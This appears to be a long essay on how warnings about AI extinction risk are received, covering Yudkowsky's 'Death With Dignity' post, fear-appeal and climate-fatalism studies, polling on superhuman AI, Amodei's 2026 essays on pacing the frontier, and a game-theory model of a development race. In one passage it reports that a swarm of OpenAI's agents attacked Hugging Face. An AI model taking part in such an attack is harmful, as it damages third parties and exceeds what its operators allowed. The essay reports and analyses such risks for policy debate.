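On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should try to die with slightly more dignity.

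Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, using the odds of human survival, which are the chance that people survive divided by the chance that they don't. Each doubling of the odds earns humanity one more unit of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to about 2 percent counts for as much as raising it from 50 percent to about 67 percent. The definition was meant to keep people working, since a tiny improvement to a tiny chance hardly seems worth the trouble when measured as a plain probability. Yudkowsky joked that doubling the chance would only take it from 0 percent to 0 percent.

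He also rejected the fatalist reading in advance. In a list of imagined questions and answers, he called it ridiculous to think that dignity meant accepting death and not fighting, because that would not improve the odds. But he added that he was trying a little less hard than before and felt he had earned it.

Many readers took the post as a message of despair anyway. It drew more than 500 comments. One reader swore at the framing and said that, emotionally, it amounted to giving up. Another couldn't see how it would make anyone happier or more productive. A third wrote about crying over the post and asked for guidance on how to live with the belief that humanity was doomed. But at least two people who had assumed that experts had the problem under control decided to work on alignment themselves once they learned otherwise.

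Ladish made the most careful criticism in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but found the framing "demotivating and depressing". He pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly turns up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and that the phrase ordinarily means not fighting the inevitable. He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly "plays to their outs" by working out which unlikely cards could still win the game and planning for one of them to turn up. Ladish thought that his strategy and Yudkowsky's were identical and that only the name differed. If he is right, a phrase can discourage people who agree on the odds and on what to do, even if the text defines it several paragraphs later.

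Another reader said their brother had decided not to worry about AI at all, because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with something like a cult around him. The brother had stopped listening rather than lost hope. Losing people this way is just as bad for a campaign and much harder to notice, because people who stop listening seldom leave comments.

These replies come from people who cared enough about AI to read and answer a long post, so they can't show how the public would react. The post is also a poor test of the word "unsolvable", because Yudkowsky was pessimistic about politics too. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world a year or so later. He described a problem that nobody would solve in time and a race that nobody could stop, which together amount to fate however they are worded.

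Two years later his institute, MIRI, reported that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024). It made public communication and policy change its top priority. A reader of its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum drew the same conclusion, that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capabilities work. For these people, the belief that alignment is out of reach led to a campaign once they also thought a halt was possible.

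It doesn't always. In 2023 a user of the same forum, who thought nobody could align an AGI for long, objected to calls for a pause. The user believed that governments couldn't really stop the research and would only drive it into secrecy, and that technological progress had done more than anything else to reduce suffering. The user thought the work should go ahead and wasn't in despair.

### A ban as the solution

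Campaigners can reasonably reply to Wildavsky that a ban is itself a proposed solution. They want governments to address companies' attempts to build superintelligence, and a government can act on that whether or not anyone solves alignment. On this view, audiences hear "unsolvable" as fate only when the speaker doesn't also say what governments can do.

Doctors made a similar argument about nuclear war. In 1962 a group of Boston physicians estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a nuclear attack on their city would leave about 1,700 injured people for every doctor still able to work. They concluded that medicine could do nothing useful afterwards, and that doctors should therefore help to prevent the war. They had told the public that the problem was medically unsolvable, and that claim became the centre of a campaign. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear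 War, which carried on the argument, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

That campaign reached large audiences, but it didn't persuade everyone to act. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on American reactions to the prospect of nuclear war. Most people expected such a war to be catastrophic and did nothing about it. Activists differed from them mainly in believing that their own political efforts could have some effect. The doctors had proposed something people could do, but much of the public apparently didn't believe it would help.

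The answer to Wildavsky also raises a new difficulty, because people can understand the action being called for and still oppose it. *Against Doom & Pause AI*, by Gyges, describes the campaigners' position as the belief that advanced AI will "inevitably" kill everyone, so that the only rational response is to ban it for a long time or forever. That description also leaves out the "if", but Gyges understands that the campaigners want a ban, and objects because AI seems to be a roughly normal science with normal, if possibly larger, dangers. On this view, campaigning for a ban makes it harder to get more modest measures, such as safety evaluations and criteria for releasing a model. If critics like Gyges are typical, fatalism is a smaller problem for the campaigners than opposition from people who understand what they want.

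### Telling people it is too late

The most evidence on fatalism comes from research on climate change, because many people have called it unstoppable and pollsters have asked about it for years. *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), by Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith, used surveys from a number of countries to compare people who thought climate change was beyond anyone's control with people who didn't. The fatalists were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem.

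The critics would predict this pattern, but a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the belief or the reluctance to act came first. Someone who doesn't want to pay higher energy bills may find it convenient to believe that paying would be useless. Even if the belief does reduce action, the study doesn't show whether gloomy messages produce the belief.

Fatalism about the climate also seems less common than gloomy talk suggests. In American surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, only a little over one in ten people say it is too late to do anything about global warming. Yet when Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The surveys covered different people, but the gap is so wide that many who agree with the phrase are probably expressing alarm rather than making a forecast,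 and they need not have given up.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came closer to testing the critics' claim in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They gave 97 Berkeley students news articles about global warming that began with the same facts but ended with either the disasters that might follow or possible solutions. Among students who read about the disasters, those who believed strongly that the world is fair tended to become more sceptical of global warming. Feinberg and Willer thought that a catastrophe falling on innocent people contradicted this belief, so the students doubted the catastrophe instead. The students' reaction resembles that of the man who dismissed Yudkowsky as an alarmist. The study is small, though, and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

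Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer. In 1965, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some booklets also included a map showing the campus health centre and asked students to plan when they would go. About 28 percent of the students given the map and planning exercise got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of those who only read about the danger. Students who read the more frightening booklets were no more likely to get vaccinated. But none of the students in a comparison group who received the plan without any warning about tetanus went, so the fear had some effect.

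Since then, psychologists have disagreed about what happens when a warning includes no remedy. Kim Witte argued in the 1990s that people first judge the threat and then whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, and if they don't, they control their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen found that strong warnings with strong reassurance about the remedy changed behaviour the most, and strong warnings with weak reassurance produced the most defensiveness.

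A larger meta-analysis gave the critics less support. Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do what it recommended (0.43 against 0.21), but messages without that still worked, and the team found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Two years earlier, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and his colleagues had reached a more pessimistic result by using only the few experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately. They found that a threat changed behaviour only when people also had a remedy they believed in.

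Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Peters and his colleagues excluded many experiments that couldn't separate the effects of threat and remedy, which gave them a cleaner comparison but far less data. Neither result transfers easily to AI. Almost all of the messages concerned things a person can do alone, such as stopping smoking or getting vaccinated, and even a smoking warning that mentions no remedy has an obvious one. No individual can prevent a superintelligence just by choosing not to build one. Preventing it takes political action, and a citizen has to believe that other citizens and governments will join in.

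A more recent test included a task that took some effort. Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team (2024) tried eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The one meant to frighten people with facts about climate change increased their sharing of climate information on social media the most, by about 12 percent. But people who had read it did less work on a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If warnings about AI have the same effect, campaigners will see lively discussion online and may overestimate how many people are prepared to act.

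### Making peace with the inevitable

When something seems certain, people can despair, but they can also adjust their preferences. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people before the American presidential election of 2000 and gave them different information about who was likely to win. Democrats and Republicans both found a Bush or Gore presidency more attractive when they thought it more likely. People who supported neither party didn't adjust their views. In a second study, 203 students did much the same with changes in their tuition fees, as long as the changes were big enough to matter to them.

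Kristin Laurin later looked for this effect outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), comparing people's attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force. People in Ontario responded similarly to a ban on smoking in certain places, as did Americans to Donald Trump's presidency after his inauguration. In those few days, the only thing that had changed about the bans and the presidency was that they had begun.

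This suggests that speakers who call superintelligence inevitable may make people like it more, which is bad news for its opponents. But another experiment suggests that a small amount of doubt can reverse the effect. Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Those who read that the government had definitely decided on the change favoured it more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably happen, but might not, favoured it less, apparently because they still felt able to resist.

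If the experiment's result applies to AI, the difference between "will be built" and "will probably be built unless we stop it" would matter more than the odds suggest. The claim that alignment is unsolvable would then do no harm of this kind by itself, because it isn't about whether anyone will build the system. I would be wary of relying heavily on the result, since a lower speed limit is a small annoyance with an obvious benefit. Nobody has shown that people can talk themselves into accepting a serious risk of extinction, though they might talk themselves into doubting the risk and looking forward to cures for disease.

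### Legislators and AI stories

Officials may respond differently from the public, because their job is to find something to act on. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested how American state legislators react to different messages about AI. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators, and randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only basic information about the think tank. Every email included an invitation to a webinar.

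Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely than the comparison group to click on the material or sign up for the webinar. The expert information did about as well as the stories. Whether an email stressed economic competition or ethical harm also made no difference.

The experiment shows that a story can get a busy legislator to open a link, which matters because attention is scarce, but it doesn't show that stories change votes. Kingdon's argument implies that legislators would lose interest when a story leaves them nothing to do. The six emails didn't test that, because every story in them described a problem someone could act on. A police department can stop relying on a faulty match, and a legislature can spend money to compete with China.

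### What people expect and what they want

If people treat superintelligence as fate, those who expect it should be less inclined to oppose it. The best survey for testing this is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the pollster Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it had an interest in the result.

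Respondents first read that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that some people argue for developing it while others warn against it. When the pollsters asked how it would be developed, 67 percent thought it would be, and 23 percent thought the government or the limits of technology would prevent it. When they asked how it should be developed, 64 percent said never, or only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, a group the institute calls "not bought in". Thirty percent of all adults chose "never".

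The pollsters also scored people on how much they knew about what AI can already do. The table compares the two answers for each group. The last column gives the smallest possible share of people who gave both answers, which is the sum of the other two columns minus 100 percent.

| Knowledge of AI | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Say never, or only once it is safe | Must hold both views |
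|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% | at least 49% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% | at least 30% |
| Low | 54% | 49% | at least 3% |
| All adults | 67% | 64% | at least 31% |

So nearly a third of American adults, and about half of the best-informed, expect superhuman AI and object to building it on current terms. Groups that are more likely to expect it are also more likely to object. If expecting the technology made people accept it, we would see the opposite. But knowledge may be raising both expectation and objection, and comparisons between groups can hide a different pattern among individuals. To settle the matter, the institute would have to publish how the same people answered both questions.

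People who describe themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge don't fit the pattern. Only 59 percent of them expect superhuman AI to be developed, but 46 percent support unrestricted development, a far higher share than in the best-scoring group. They seem to like the technology for reasons unrelated to whether they think it is inevitable.

People can also expect something without thinking it unavoidable, as when they campaign against a bad law they expect to pass. Survey respondents gave a forecast, not a view on whether anyone could change the outcome, so the results may overstate how many people are fatalists.

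Support for stopping depends on the wording. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary of the same poll, reports that 64 percent support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers have proved it safe, and 73 percent support "slow, heavily regulated" development. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. Some of them probably agreed with any proposal that sounded careful.

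Other pollsters have asked about speed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly". Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a campaign group's digest of polls, reports that 66 percent of Americans told Ipsos in March 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Neither question mentions a halt or whether slowing down is possible.

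The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more awkward for people who call alignment unsolvable. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can provide that guarantee for a superintelligence, so a campaigner who agrees with him has to persuade these voters to give up on the off switch before they will consider a ban.

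### The experiment that would test the message

No published experiment appears to have tested what people do when they hear that alignment is unsolvable. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event.

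The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Estimates changed most among people who had heard little about the subject. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, so the higher estimates didn't make the audience lose interest in acting.

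But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. In the question about risk, the researchers also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so the answers measure how dangerous the audience thought AI would be if nobody intervened. They didn't ask whether people thought anyone could intervene, which a test of fatalism needs to measure.

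Researchers have run randomised studies on related questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of several passages, including a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks to society, mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Both studies vary how alarming the reading is, but not whether the problem has a technical solution or whether the reader learns of something that would prevent the harm.

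A suitable experiment would vary only those two things. Four groups would read the same description of the danger. Two of them would then read that researchers may learn to make superintelligence safe, and the other two that nobody can. One group in each pair would also read how governments could ban the training of such systems and check that companies complied. A fifth group would read about something unrelated.

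Afterwards the researchers would ask how likely somebody is to build a superintelligence, how likely a catastrophe is if somebody does, and whether governments could and should stop anyone from building one. They would also need to give people the chance to do something that takes a little effort, such as writing to a representative, because the climate study suggests that opinions and effort can move in opposite directions. They should ask the same questions again some weeks later.

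If the critics are right, people who read only that nobody can make superintelligence safe will think it more certain to arrive, and will do less about it, than people who read only that researchers may succeed. If the campaigners are right, people who also read about a ban will support it more when the problem is described as unsolvable than when it is described as solvable. Both could be true. The important figure is therefore how much describing a ban changes the effect of the word "unsolvable". This is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes many people.

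For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, each of the four main groups needs about 31 people divided by the square of the effect's size in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 785 people per group, or 3,100 in total. An effect of 0.1 would take about 12,600 in total, which is expensive but still far fewer than the climate researchers recruited.

The researchers should also ask every participant to summarize the text in their own words. The dispute depends on whether people keep the "if" in the warning, and the researchers could count how many do.

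## The claim that no one can stop the race

A listener can understand that the warning about superintelligence is conditional and still take it as a prediction of catastrophe if he believes that somebody will build it whatever any government or company decides. This belief, the inevitability claim, goes further than the forecasts people gave to pollsters. If an AI catastrophe is fated, it may be because no one can stop the race, rather than because alignment has been proved impossible.

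### The claim and the reasons for it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the plainest statements of the claim in his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the formula for powerful AI was so simple that the technology was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He argued that if one company refused to build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the prize was enormous and nobody could enforce a halt on them.

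The remark about the transistor is a different argument from the remarks about rivals. It suggests that several people could arrive at powerful AI independently, as two chemists did when they isolated oxygen in the 1770s. But developers of superintelligence need huge numbers of advanced chips. Amodei relied on this in the same essay when he proposed denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to slow them for a few years. If governments can delay a technology by withholding a component, it isn't inevitable in any strong sense. That leaves the argument about rivals, which is that no one can slow everyone, though many people can slow somebody else.

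Amodei did not think disaster was inevitable. He called that idea "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and he disputed the theory that training must produce AI systems that seek power. So he treated it as settled that people would build the technology, but thought the outcome was still open. Yampolskiy takes nearly the opposite position when he asks for a ban.

His remark about self-fulfilling beliefs also applies to the race. If each company expects its rivals to carry on, each will carry on, and their expectations will prove correct. Some companies have written this expectation into their rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's change of February 2026, which made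 its willingness to pause depend on its lead, follows the same logic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's closing pages as a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless.

### What made the slope so steep

In Stone's terms, the race is a complex cause, since harm would come from a whole system of rivals that no single actor controls, and a catastrophe could happen without any of them wanting it.

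Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) developed a version of this idea for AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in Lawfare. Analysts had been sorting the dangers into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, to examine how a technology changes the pressures on decision-makers and how those pressures in turn shape the technology.

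Their best example is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

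Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from other risks by imagining one person behaving differently. If a terrorist loses access to a weapon, or an engineer takes more care, the danger may fall a lot. When the risk is structural, "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" by such a change. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

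Amodei makes the same point about the company that stops. But in January he mostly treated the pressure on companies as given, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked who could reduce it. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on every company at once. No authority can do that between countries, so governments would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, then find ways to detect and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this very hard but pointed to the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as precedents. The second is a mixed precedent, because the United States withdrew from it in 2002, thirty years after signing.

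A structural story can also excuse too much. Competition explains why Uber's engineers wanted to turn the brake off, but they were still the ones who did it, and someone at the company could have overruled them.

### Three manifestos and the future they leave open

Writers on AI differ in how much of the future they leave to human decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three programmatic texts on this point. The first, MIRI's *The Problem*, warns of extinction. In the second, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that technology and free markets can solve any material problem. The third, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), concentrates on the harm AI already does to marginalised communities.

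Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the writing of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They called MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats catastrophe as virtually certain unless governments halt development. On their reading, Andreessen takes prosperity for granted as long as regulators stay out of the way. DAIR's researchers reject determinism, yet they expect AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against it. Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy.

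The last clause answers much of the charge of fatalism, because the warning has an "unless" in it. Still, two scholars who had read the text closely called it fatalistic, which is awkward for MIRI's campaigners. If close readers took it that way, people who hear it once on a podcast probably will too.

Their other point, that each text leaves its readers very few things to do, is harder to answer. A reader who doubts the one remedy a text offers is left with its prediction. This criticism applies most to MIRI's text, because its remedy, an international "off switch" for AI development, needs the cooperation of governments that distrust each other. Of the three, only DAIR's researchers treat declining to build a system as an ordinary decision, available to anyone who thinks the system harmful.

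Three texts can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. But they cite an earlier study in which Bareis and Katzenbach read the AI policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. So the governments that would have to negotiate a halt all believe it would be pointless, and each can quote the others in support.

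### What Amodei changed his mind about

During 2026 some people inside the race began to speak of it differently. In June Amodei was still mainly concerned that governments were too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He treated AI's speed as fixed and thought politics had to catch up.

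In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted countries to coordinate on a slowdown, a way to verify it, and the same rules for every company at the same time. The public list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied it on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). One would expect people who accept the structural diagnosis to demand that the rules apply to every company at once, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground without making anyone much safer.

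In September, Amodei (2026) took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier he had called substantial slowing untenable. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

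His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

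He changed his position less than the two quotations suggest. In January he had already proposed that democracies use chip controls to gain a few years' lead and use some of that time to build more carefully. He kept that idea in September. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted the democracies' lead to be as large as possible and thought a global pause unlikely. He no longer claimed that nobody could slow the pace, but he still believed that somebody would build powerful AI.

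The January argument about inevitability hardly named any actors. It told a story about a simple formula, a "glittering prize" and a civilisation caught in a trap. The September essay included companies that could admit evaluators and governments that could write rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei prefers regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He was more reluctant to say who had caused the problem than who could fix it. He blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and asked every company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is good advice for preventing another attack, but it also spreads the responsibility for that one.

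Amodei came closer to naming a cause on November 30, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern them. He rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In Stone's terms, he had moved the danger from complex cause towards inadvertent cause, where its size depends on how careful the builders are.

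Amodei's proposals were also firmer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. He wanted compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

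### Infeasible, undesirable or both

Even so, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he said, "we would stop".

Only the first ground concerns the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei to separate the grounds by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz presumed the answer was no. If so, the claim that no one can stop the race isn't what keeps Anthropic building, and even a perfect treaty with China would not resolve the disagreement. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of how Anthropic would know when it could no longer build safely.

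The promise to stop is hard to reconcile with the January essay. If others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, Anthropic would gain the world very little time by dropping out, yet Amodei says it would drop out anyway. He may think that a company shouldn't build something it believes it can't make safe, whatever others do. The claim that the race is inevitable doesn't refute this moral reason. Some legislators want to apply the same principle to everyone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

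### Trump says no

The September proposal depended on the American government, and President Trump turned it down. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which described the plan as a way to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

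These reactions make a slowdown less likely, but they count against the strict form of the inevitability claim, because nobody would need to refuse a slowdown that was impossible. Trump had a decision to make, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had just publicly supported the other choice. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Trump's refusal was also only partial. By November, Amodei had thanked the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and for an accord with the industry that endorsed something like embedded evaluators.

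Some critics objected to who was calling for pacing. A writer in The American Conservative thought that pacing would produce a cartel, because established companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones can't. Anthropic stands to gain from rules that slow its competitors, although Amodei said in November that his rules should apply only to the companies at the frontier. Companies that believe the race can't be stopped also benefit from that belief, because it gives them an excuse to keep building.

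### Two developers and a coin toss

An invented example with two developers shows how a race can continue even when both would prefer to stop. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both build, a coin toss decides which gains 10 and which loses 5, so each gains 2.5 on average. If neither builds, each gets 0. But if either builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which each developer loses 100 instead of getting the payoff above.

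The table gives one developer's expected result.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* | 2.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* |

If the rival builds, the risk of catastrophe already exists, so a developer that holds back only loses the race. Building is better by 7.5(1 − *p*), which is above zero unless catastrophe is certain. If the rival holds back, building is better when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 100*p*, or when *p* is below 10/110, about 9 percent. Both developers would be better off if neither built when 100*p* is more than 2.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2.5/102.5, about 2.4 percent.

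Here are the results for three values of *p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 1.5 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −2.6 | −9.8 | 0 |
| 20% | −12 | −18 | −24 | 0 |

At 1 percent, both developers benefit from the race, but everyone else bears the risk without sharing the prize. A government would therefore have reason to object even if the companies did not.

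Between about 2.4 and 9 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5 percent, each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each expects to lose 2.6. Each could have had 0 if both had held back. Agreeing to hold back won't help, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. A government with power over both could solve the problem by penalizing building. At 5 percent, any penalty above about 7.1 would make holding back the better choice, even against a rival who built. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from this kind of problem.

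Above 9 percent, building alone has a negative expected result, so a developer who is sure that the rival will hold back wants to hold back too. A developer who expects the rival to build still wants to build. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to build, and which happens depends on trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real race between states has this form. Superintelligence looks worth racing for if it would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, but in their view these same assumptions make the race so dangerous that cooperation is the better strategy.

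The example also shows how much each developer must trust its rival to hold back. At *p* = 10 percent, holding back is worthwhile only if the developer is about 87 percent sure that its rival will do the same. That threshold falls to one-third at *p* = 20 percent and about 8 percent at *p* = 50 percent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The values for the prize and the losses are made up, and the results depend on them. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, as people who say the winner of AI wins everything seem to think, building alone would be worthwhile until *p* reached 50 percent. If the penalty for losing the race were 50 instead of 5, a developer facing a 20 percent risk would have to be two-thirds sure, instead of one-third, that its rival would hold back. Politicians who describe defeat as unbearable therefore make a truce harder to reach, even if everyone agrees about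 the danger.

The example also assumes that the risk doesn't depend on who builds or how many do. If each new system instead carries a separate chance *p* of catastrophe, a developer who thinks *p* is above about 7 percent should hold back even if a rival builds, because joining would add to the danger. But a developer may think it is more careful than its rival. If its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has 20 percent, the advantage of joining the race is 11.5, compared with 6 if both systems carried the 20 percent risk. This is the usual defence of a safety-minded company at the frontier.

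In the example, the developers choose once and cannot watch each other. Real companies and governments respond to each other for years and can slow down on the condition that others do too, which should make cooperation easier. But cooperation gets harder with more competitors. If five rivals decide independently and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. The example also assumes that holding back has no downside, which Amodei would dispute because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

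Finally, trust is easier to build when each side can see what the other is doing. The New Indian Express's columnist points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. He adds that a data centre training a more powerful AI looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

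### When only one side believes it

If both developers come to believe that nobody can align a superintelligence and that an unaligned one would probably be catastrophic, *p* rises for both. The careful developer also loses its special reason to compete, because care no longer makes its system safer. When *p* is 99 percent, each would hold back if it saw even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other would hold back too. If the other built anyway, joining the race would improve a developer's expected result by only 0.075. This makes Amodei's promise to stop more understandable, because a developer convinced the danger was overwhelming would give up almost nothing by stopping alone.

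Belief in the danger has much less effect when only one side holds it. Suppose the first developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the second at 1 percent. The second will build whatever the first does. The first knows this, and by its own estimates joining the race is worth −18 and staying out −24, so it builds as well. If it were convinced enough to drop out, the second would still build, and catastrophe would be just as likely as if the first had never worried.

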